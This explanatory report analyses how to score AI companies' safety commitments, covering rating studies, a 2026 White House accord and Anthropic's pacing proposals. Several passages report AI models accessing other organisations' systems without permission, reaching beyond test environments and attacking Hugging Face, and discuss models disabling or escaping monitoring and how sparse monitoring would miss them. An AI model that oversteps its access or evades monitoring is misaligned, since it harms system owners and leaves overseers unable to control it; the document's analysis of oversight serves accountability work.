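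The scorers gave "we may consider" fewer marks than "we will", and most of the frameworks used discretionary language for important steps such as pausing development. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, both lost marks for changing "would" or "will" to "may". No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies learn than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

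They also listed three limits. They read only the frameworks, so they could not tell whether companies did more or less than they had written. They scored whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. And reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserved 25 or 50 per cent. The study's text and tables also give different figures in places, such as 38 and 42 per cent for the governance score of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means very little.

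These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's index that month used SaferAI's indicators but its own panel of judges, which graded Anthropic's framework B−, OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C, Meta's C− and xAI's D. Most of the gap between a B− and 34 per cent probably comes from the scale, because SaferAI measured companies against what mature, dangerous industries do, a benchmark it called aspirational.

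### Scoring what the companies did

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had done by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator. A 1 meant they had found enough evidence in the company's own publications. They excluded leaks and press reports so that each company controlled the evidence about itself.

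The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (four). The July 2023 group averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the commitments changed anything.

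| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft | 17% or 23% |

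Missing evidence counted as 0. But only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that protected its model weights but published nothing about it would get the same 0 as one that left them unprotected. The researchers acknowledged this, but argued that companies that had made such public promises should be able to show some evidence of keeping them.

They did the opposite with promises that did not apply. Eight of the sixteen companies made no image or audio models but got full marks for labelling the output of such models. Those marks gave each of them four points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total.

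It is safer to record "kept", "broken" and "no evidence" separately and then report a range. If a company demonstrably kept k of its n promises, and there is no evidence either way about u of them, the share it kept lies between

k ÷ n and (k + u) ÷ n.

If none of the scores of zero in the White House study was a proven breach, OpenAI satisfied between 83 and 100 per cent of the indicators and Apple between 13 and 100 per cent. Apple's range is wide because the public knows little about what it did.

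Some of the 1s are uncertain too. One commitment was to "protect children", with no indication of how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also disagreed with some companies' accounts of their own conduct. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it had not said that the scheme covered its AI systems.

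### Did the Seoul signatories publish?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025 is much easier to score. The Midas Project (2025) tracked the original sixteen signatories and reported just after the deadline that most had not met every part of what they had signed. Four more companies joined later, and eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's December 2025 list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Stelling and colleagues named only six that had failed to publish, leaving out IBM and Samsung without saying why.

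The Future of Life Institute found that two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The institute reports that companies without frameworks still gained a little credit for signing safety commitments. Signing may deserve some credit at first, but a promise that remains unkept after the deadline should count against the company.

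Publication was easy to score, but a fair scorer would have to mark most signatories "no evidence" on the promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds.

### An average or the weakest check?

A scorer also has to decide how to combine marks. Suppose a company's policy contains this rule:

> If a model disables any of its monitoring, we will shut down every copy within one hour and keep it shut down for 14 days. Nobody may waive this rule.

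The rule is clearly worded and has no obvious escape clause, so a reader might give it 9 out of 10 for each. But the company lets no outsiders see its logs and forbids staff to discuss them. Outsiders wouldn't find out if the company ignored the rule, so the rule scores 0 for outside detection.

The table compares this rule with two others. The first is the same rule plus an auditor who reads the logs twice a year, and the second is a mediocre promise that scores 5 on everything.

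| Promise | Wording | Escape clauses | Outside detection | Average | Weakest | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown rule | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Shutdown rule with auditor | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7.7 | 5 | 41% |
| Mediocre promise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 13% |

The average ranks the secret shutdown rule above the mediocre promise, even though outsiders could never catch the company breaking it. Using the weakest mark corrects this, because a breach is caught only if somebody sees it, the words cover it and no exception excuses it. Multiplying the marks also corrects this, and it separates the two promises whose weakest mark is 5. If each mark is roughly the chance that a breach meets that condition, the auditor raises the chance of catching one from zero to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41 per cent.

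Alaga and colleagues also worried about averages. They wrote that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not be praiseworthy, and they advised against a single overall grade. For anyone who wanted one, they suggested multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. The weights would not affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's total by the same number. A grader who wants effectiveness to count for more could square that score instead.

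The weakest mark is a poor overall score when the items do not depend on each other. A company with no reward scheme for finding flaws may still label its images well, so an average suits the eight White House commitments. The weakest mark also becomes useless when there are many items. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on at least one of the 65 criteria, so all would get zero overall. The Future of Life Institute's index averages grades over six areas. Grading by the weakest area instead would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six companies would all get an F, even though Meta's average is four times Mistral's.

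A sensible compromise is to score each promise by its weakest check, then average the scores, giving more weight to important promises. Otherwise, a company could raise its average by adding trivial promises, such as publishing newsletters.

### When two raters disagree

Two people who scored promises by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this. If p is the share of items on which two raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

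κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e).

If two raters mark each of 100 promises as testable or not, a chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when they agree on every promise and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

| | Second rater: testable | Second rater: not testable |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: testable | 2 | 8 |
| First rater: not testable | 8 | 82 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 promises. But each called 10 per cent of the promises testable, so they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11. Both raters consider most of the promises untestable, but they hardly agree on which ones are testable.

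In the White House study, two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues called this "substantial agreement" but did not report a kappa. If both raters gave a 1 about 53 per cent of the time, as in the final scores, chance agreement would be about 50 per cent and kappa about 0.51. On a widely used scale, that is moderate agreement, and "substantial" starts at 0.61. It is still much higher than the kappa for the invented pair, who agreed 84 per cent of the time.

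Disagreement can be a finding about the promise. Wang and colleagues traced much of theirs to ambiguous wording in the commitments. If two careful people read the same evidence and can't agree whether a company kept its word, the promise has probably failed the check on wording. (One of them may also have missed a document, so it is worth comparing sources before blaming the text.)

This works only if the raters score separately and somebody records their scores before they talk. Alaga and colleagues warned that participants in a Delphi study may shift their views towards those of the best-known expert in the group. At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion first and others reviewed the result, which catches mistakes but can't show how much two people scoring independently would have differed. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders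 can't calculate how much they disagreed.

### Letting others correct a score

Scorers should publish every mark so that readers can find errors that an average would hide. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave the average score for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data company. The table of individual marks gives it all three points, but the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. Removing those three points lowers the average from 22.9 to 16.7 per cent. The researchers released a justification and references for every mark, so a reader can look up those three and decide which figure is right.

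Quotations also help when a scorer has an interest in the result. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which then came third of the twelve. The study discloses SaferAI's role and prints the passages behind the marks. G42 got 90 per cent for outside audits because it promises "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". Anthropic got 75 per cent for a roughly annual outside review limited to whether it followed its procedures. A sceptic could argue that checking compliance is no broader than checking procedures, so G42 should also get 75. G42 also promises to seek outside advice on its safety tests, which might justify the higher mark. Anyone can read the two passages and judge, and changing one mark in 65 would probably barely move G42's total.

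Fifteen researchers rated AI companies' safety policies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the scoring spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

### Do ratings reward paperwork?

Amazon scored highest in the SaferAI study for describing how it protects its models from theft, with 74 per cent. It filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. Amazon's security may well be better than xAI's, but the scores show only that Amazon wrote more about it.

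Companies outside the five leading developers earned the top mark on 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria. The leaders may have something to learn from them. But as Stelling and colleagues noted, companies not building the most dangerous models may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to carry them out.

One way to test whether good documents go with good conduct is to compare the two studies, which have eight companies in common.

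| Company | Framework score (SaferAI) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean identical order). That is mildly encouraging, since we would expect a weaker correlation if the frameworks were only for show. But both studies relied on what companies published, so the table may only show that some companies publish more than others. A better test would compare framework scores with evidence that companies don't control, such as the findings of embedded evaluators.

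Ratings also favour companies that resemble the ones the scorers had in mind. Mistral complained to Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Wang and colleagues made a related point about the White House commitments, which asked some companies to protect model weights even though they mostly do not develop models. Raters should allow for such differences, but Mistral's complaint does not explain why the company never published the framework it promised in Seoul.

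The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* raised the opposite danger, that developers given very precise requirements would "check the boxes" and stop using their judgement. The risk is real, but when requirements are vague, nobody can tell good judgement from none. Paperwork also has some value, because a firm written promise gives employees, journalists and, under laws like SB 53, prosecutors something to hold the company to.

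Raters can make empty promises less rewarding by checking whether each one was kept when it falls due. xAI would keep any marks its framework earned for promising to share evaluation results, but raters would note beside them that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card.

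## Worked judgements: proposals from AI companies and the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement with one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

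The first check is to sort the sentences into value statements, commitments and predictions. The signatories' statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" is a value statement (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The core of the Accord is four "layers of controls and audits", which are commitments because the companies accepted them whether or not they become law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord makes no explicit predictions, but it will work only if companies fix the problems their own staff find and there are enough competent auditors.

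| Layer | Actor | Trigger | Deadline | Who outside could detect a breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on dangerous abilities, alignment and hacking | Each company | Training or deploying a frontier model | None | The victim, if a model hacks someone | Lawsuits under existing law, if a model does damage |
| Internal team that checks the controls and gets faults fixed | Each company | None needed | None | Nobody, unless someone leaks | None |
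| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Each company | None needed | None | Anyone, if companies name their auditors | None |
| Independent board committee that receives the reports | Each company's board | None needed | None | Investors, if the company discloses its committees | None |

The empty deadline column does the most damage. A signatory with no outside auditor in 2028 could answer that it was still choosing one.

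One clause avoids this problem. The internal controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single instance would break that promise, and the owner of the hacked system would have every reason to report it. The clause also forbids something that happens. By the time they signed, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

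A company whose model hacked a stranger could reply that it had promised controls, not perfect results. The word "ensure" weakens that reply but doesn't rule it out. "Unintended" is also unclear when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, since the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not.

The rest of the layer fails the clairvoyance test, because someone who could see the future would still have to ask how good controls must be to count as "robust", and which dangers belong to "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

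The second layer calls for each company to "empower" an internal team, and a company that already has a safety team can say it has done so. A breach would be very hard to detect from outside. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails. Without them, the public would have had no way to tell whether a team was empowered.

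The clauses on controls and auditors have no "where feasible" qualifier and no exception for careless rivals. A company has little need for either, because promising "robust" controls without a deadline already lets it largely decide what to do and when.

### What the outside auditor would test

The third layer most resembles verification. The auditor must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". But the company decides how these are intended to operate. Suppose it designs its monitoring to read one in every thousand sessions in which a model works. If the monitoring does so, the auditor can say it is operating as intended. A model that misbehaved in 20 sessions would still have only about a 2 per cent chance of being noticed (1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02).

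A company could fail this audit by switching its monitoring off, but not by having monitoring that was too weak from the start, which is the more likely fault. The privacy assessments of Google had the same flaw.

The other audit questions have thin answers. The third layer does not define "independent" or specify what the auditor may see, and it leaves the company to choose and presumably pay for the audit. The findings go to the board committee, with no duty to publish them. A version that a company could fail might read as follows, with invented numbers:

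> By 31 March 2027 each of us will name an outside assessor and give it our monitoring logs. Every six months the assessor will stage 200 attacks on our monitoring, using a model told to misbehave and methods we do not know in advance. It will publish the number we caught. If we catch fewer than 190, we will stop using our newest model internally until we pass a repeat test.

This would fit on the page that the signatures left free.

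### Morally binding

Nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball noted that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission is the agency that can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

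The lack of a fine may matter less than it seems. In the earlier invented example, a company gained from a breach only if it was worth more than $3.7 million. Removing the fine lowers that threshold to $3.5 million, but if the lack of any public report also cuts the chance of detection from 50 to 10 per cent, the threshold falls to $700,000. If the signatories made only one improvement, publishing the auditors' findings would deter breaches more than agreeing to a fine of the size used in California.

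Companies face some legal consequences anyway, whether or not they signed the Accord. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a Californian law against unauthorised computer access, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### Is a short voluntary text a useful first step?

Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord "is a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions about governing AI unanswered. That post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, uses the Accord's other title. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

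The optimists have a decent case. A bill can take years, while the Accord got six companies with very different attitudes to safety to endorse outside audits and board oversight in one day. A company that has signed will find it harder to tell Congress that outside audits are a bad idea. The Seoul commitments offer some support too. They were also short and voluntary, but a dozen companies published frameworks, and California later required large developers to have one.

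However, the Accord has no deadline, unlike the Seoul promise that worked best. On legislation, it states only that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier congressional task force. This lends some support to Hagendorff's old worry that a voluntary code can make legislators feel they need not act. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

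The claim that the Accord is a first step is a prediction, and its supporters could make it testable. For example, they could predict that at least four of the six companies will have published findings from an outside auditor by 30 September 2027.

The clearest action so far is OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, which it presented as meeting the Accord. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access in October, but Amodei had promised that 17 days before the Accord, so it can't be credited to the Accord. Besides, METR's October assessment at Anthropic concerned how much AI was speeding up research, not whether the company's controls work. The fair mark for any signatory that has yet to name an auditor is "no evidence", since it has missed no deadline.

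The promise to meet regularly is weaker still, because the companies could keep it without agreeing on anything. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry standards body in July 2026, and the signatories' meetings could conceivably grow into one. A standards body becomes testable when it has a list of members, a date for its first standard and the power to announce that a member has failed to meet it.

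### What Anthropic promised, asked for and predicted

Amodei's two essays are longer and harder to sort. The first, from September, proposed "pacing the frontier", which he explained as giving companies enough time to make their models safe without halting progress. In mid-November, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) objected that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly answered this objection on 30 November with a set of numbers.

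| | September essay | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promises | Host embedded evaluators; redouble its work on safety | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones; delay training its next model until January; move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security; hold back general releases until its filters against misuse improve; stop if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely |
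| Requests to governments | Limits on the pace of AI among democracies; coordination with authoritarian states | Five principles for federal legislation |
| Predictions | AI agents could soon be able to take over the internet; an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | The right choices can make the risks "very small"; rivals will copy good practices |

The request in the middle row binds nobody, because legislators have promised nothing and Anthropic loses nothing if Congress ignores it. A request can still reveal something about the company if granting it would hurt the company. For example, Amodei asked that compliance with the new law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees with both, though it criticises much else. Anthropic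 could turn its request into a commitment by promising to support any bill that contains all five principles, even one with details it dislikes.

Most of the November promises share a weakness. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end any of them without breaking its word. It hopes to "formalize" them over time but doesn't promise to, and the essay's introduction sets no date.

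The training delay is the most definite proposal. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. If Anthropic starts before 1 January 2027, it has broken the promise. An outsider wouldn't see the run begin, but an evaluator with employee-like access might. The company could also call an early run a "test", since nothing defines how large an experiment can be before it counts as pretraining.

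It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because nobody outside the company had seen the November schedule and training runs often slip for ordinary reasons. Much of the delay was also over when Amodei announced it, so the essay was partly a report of what the company had already done. He wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", but named no result that the company must achieve before training starts. Anthropic could therefore start in January with both problems unsolved and still have fully kept its promise.

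The pause in general releases has the opposite fault. Everyone would notice a release, but nobody can say when the filters will have improved enough to permit one, because even a slightly better filter is an improvement. The condition "until an outside team fails to get past the filters in 100 hours" would give the pause an end that others could check.

### Fourteen days

The main danger Amodei wants to slow is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Under the 14-day promise, Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a new model before using it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It may use the model for safety and security research immediately.

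The number is clear, but the wording around it is less clear. The wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and the promise includes no measure of that. The wait starts after training, so it doesn't cover use of an unfinished version during training. Whether work is "aimed at" a goal depends on what the researchers intended. For example, if the new model finds a fault in the code that trains later models, fixing the fault may make those models both safer and more capable.

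Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the size of the promise. He calculated that if Anthropic loses control of its models after six more generations, the waits would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days. He called the assumptions behind this figure optimistic, and they do look generous. One is that no progress happens during a wait, but Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model.

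A simple model shows how much time a wait would really buy. Suppose the old model makes research a times as fast as it would be without AI, the new model makes it b times as fast, and the wait lasts w days. The researchers fall behind by

w × (1 − a ÷ b) days.

| Wait | Old model doubles speed, new one triples it | Old model doubles speed, new one multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.7 days | 11 days |
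| 60 days | 20 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 72 days |

With the smaller jump, six waits of 14 days would delay research by 28 days, not 84. The formula also supports Amodei on one point, because a wait slows research most when the new model is much better than the old one, and those are the cases that worry people.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström complained that Anthropic won't adopt this wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other rivals will too. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. His argument depends on the prediction that a delay at Anthropic would delay the disaster rather than let a rival cause it first. But uncertainty about rivals doesn't explain the choice of 14 days. Anthropic evidently thought it could accept some unilateral delay,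 and Amodei described the six-week postponement as a substantial sacrifice in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What would show that someone had broken the speed limit?

The proposed law would forbid using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models until the waiting period ended. Amodei had a good reason to choose a waiting period, because it avoids having to decide how much human involvement is enough. Companies already use AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, and at the other extreme a model might one day build its successor "without any human intervention and understanding". A ban on the extreme alone would be easy to evade, because a company could have one person approve each step without understanding it.

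The waiting period is a speed limit only in a loose sense, because once it ends, the company may use the new model to improve the next one as quickly as it can. A rule that lorry drivers must rest between journeys likewise doesn't limit how fast they drive.

To enforce the wait, a regulator would first have to measure whether the new model was significantly more capable. Parekh reported that Amodei credited OpenAI with a new yardstick based on perplexity, which normally measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the N correct word fragments in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

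perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave it one in six would have a perplexity of 6. The law could require a wait whenever perplexity on a secret set of texts fell by 5 per cent. The clairvoyant could apply that rule. But further training by trial and error may make a model much better at research without making it much better at predicting text, so a regulator would also need tests of research ability.

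The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If a company could skip the wait whenever a model was within 5 per cent of the one before, it could make four successive improvements of 4 per cent without ever waiting, and lower perplexity by about 15 per cent in total (0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85). Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

The second measurement is of how the company uses the new model. The company could list its capability projects in advance and log every task it gives the model. Any logged task on a listed project before day 60 would then be a breach. This would miss indirect help, such as a researcher who asks the model for an idea and types it up as their own, or a "safety" project that turns out to speed up training. An embedded evaluator could look for such cases by sampling the logs and talking to staff.

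A true speed limit would restrict how much AI speeds up research. METR's October assessment at Anthropic tried to estimate that, so the idea isn't hopeless, but the company's redactions kept outsiders from fully checking the result. Until they can, a waiting period with set dates is probably the better rule.

### The other four principles

The other principles vary just as much in how close they are to a law someone could break. Parekh's summary gives enough detail to identify what each still needs.

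| Principle | A possible breach | What a bill would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A company starts training or internal use of a frontier model with no assessment | Minimum contents, so that one page does not count |
| Testing and auditing | A company releases a model that the tester has blocked | The results that would make a tester block it |
| Embedded evaluators | A company refuses evaluators a system that its staff can use | A list of systems, in place of "employee-like" |
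| Pacing the frontier | A company trains a model above a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | A way to decide when the gains match |

The requirement for risk assessments is the easiest to test because it is tied to dated events inside the company. Amodei also wants it to apply before release, when a model that staff already use may be doing harm. The last principle is the hardest to test because somebody must decide how much extra security "matches" a given increase in hacking ability, and the two have no common unit. A bill could avoid the problem by pairing a fixed level of hacking ability with a fixed security test, such as "no model that solves 60 of the 100 hacking tasks unless an outside team has failed to steal its weights in 500 hours of trying".

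### Predictions about botnets and good examples

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If no such botnet appears by September 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that this "could" happen. He can answer that the agents had the ability and that better safeguards stopped them.

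The prediction is about an ability, so testing for that ability would settle it better than waiting for a disaster. Researchers could build a closed network of 10,000 varied computers and see whether a swarm of the best models available on 12 September 2027 can seize and hold half of them for a week. Taking over the internet would be harder, so if the swarm failed this test badly, that would be strong evidence that Amodei was wrong about the date.

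Anthropic's whole strategy depends on another prediction, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". If one company adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff and customers should push others to copy it. He said he had asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that rivals almost always became more interested after a few recruits did so. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but they can see what rivals do. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors came two months after Anthropic's promise, and they count in favour of the prediction.

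Mowshowitz accepted that the effect is real but doubted that it helps overall. He argued that Anthropic's attempt to lead also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and he called its idea of the "top" "woefully inadequate". He added that applicants may praise a practice to fit in, which gives other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He also complained that Amodei asserts without argument that good management can make the risks acceptably small. Amodei's reply, in effect, is that safety depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. That is a reason to think care reduces the risk, but it doesn't show that enough care would make the risk very small, and he gives no estimate with a date or a number.

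Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disputed the same prediction on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. Evidence could affect this disagreement, and each side could say now what progress in alignment research it expects by the end of 2028.

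### "We would stop"

Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believed it was possible to build AI safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This may be the most dramatic promise in either essay, because Amodei heads a leading developer.

Writing B for "Anthropic no longer believes that it is possible to build AI safely" and S for "Anthropic stops", the promise is

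B → S.

Anthropic breaks it only if B is true and S is false. The public can see whether the company has stopped, but not what it believes. As long as Anthropic continues, it can say that it still believes, and continuing will look like proof of that belief.

Believing that it's possible to build AI safely means believing that some way exists, which the failure of one method can't refute. Anthropic's leaders could conclude that their next model would probably cause a disaster and still think that a slower or wiser developer could build a safe one, so the promise, read literally, wouldn't require them to stop. It is also unclear who "we" are. Amodei, the board and the company's researchers might stop believing this in different years, or only some of them might. And "stop" might mean ending the current training run or closing the company.

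Even an honest person whose company is worth billions of dollars will also find it hard to reach a conclusion that would mean closing it. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's earlier policy.

The promise is still falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would plainly be broken if a court case or a leak produced minutes in which the leadership agreed that nobody could make AI safe and voted to continue. Employees can also quote it in an argument with their managers. But only a few people have the knowledge and files that would contradict it.

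Anthropic could repair it by naming the evidence that would change its mind, or by letting someone else decide. For example:

> If METR reports twice in a row that our newest model escaped our monitoring in more than 5 of 100 staged attempts, we will stop training more capable models. We will resume only after METR publishes a report in which the model escaped in none of the attempts.

This trigger is much narrower than a loss of faith in safe AI, and Anthropic might reasonably prefer a different one. The company could still stop for other reasons. Lifland would think even this too little, since his group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. But he and Amodei could at least agree on whether Anthropic had kept its commitment.

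### The strongest and weakest commitments

The table scores the best and worst commitments in each document out of 10 on wording, escape clauses and outside detection. The overall score is the lowest of the three. A separate column records conduct up to early December 2026.

| Document | Commitment | Wording | Escape clauses | Outside detection | Overall | Kept so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
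| White House Accord | Strongest: ensure that models do not hack in unintended ways | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | No evidence |
| White House Accord | Weakest: empower an internal team | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | No evidence |
| Amodei, September | Strongest: host embedded evaluators | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | Yes, since October |
| Amodei, September | Weakest: redouble work on safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | No evidence |
| Amodei, November | Strongest: no pretraining of the next model before January | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Too early to say |
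| Amodei, November | Weakest: stop if the company ceases to believe in safe AI | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | No evidence |

Another rater might move any of these marks by a point or two, so the three proposals that scored five are best treated as tied. To score higher, the Accord needs a definition of "unintended", the evaluators need a list of the systems they may use, and the training delay needs independent confirmation of when the run began. METR already has staff inside Anthropic, so the company could ask them to publish that date in January.

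## Worked judgements: proposals from academics and campaigners

A government that agrees to limit AI training will want to know whether its rivals are obeying the same limit. Anthropic could invite the evaluator METR into its offices, but rival states are unlikely to let each other read their files, and from outside a data centre, a banned training run looks like any other work. A treaty on AI therefore needs a verification scheme that works even when the parties expect each other to cheat.

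Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, designed one for very large projects, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Owners would first declare, confidentially, which large clusters of chips they have and what they ran on them, including the code, the data and the finished model. Inspectors would then check four claims:

1. The declared work happened as described. Inspectors can rerun part of it on a secure computer and compare the results.
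2. The declared work obeys the rules. Inspectors can test the finished model or search its training data for forbidden material.
3. The declared chips did no other large job. Inspectors can compare the power they drew with what the declared work should need.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared cluster. Inspectors can track chip sales and listen to informers.

If all four claims are true, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale. But a cheat needs to defeat only one check and will pick the easiest, so Baker and colleagues treat a scheme as only about as strong as its weakest check. For example, even perfect monitoring of every declared chip would not detect a hidden data centre.

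The evidence would come from six sources, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chipmakers sell versions, but attackers could probably break them |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Designs only |
| Sensors outside the chips | Measurements such as power use | Early trials in 2026 |
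| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Available now, effectiveness unknown |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Available now, effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, spies, satellite images | Available now, effectiveness unknown |

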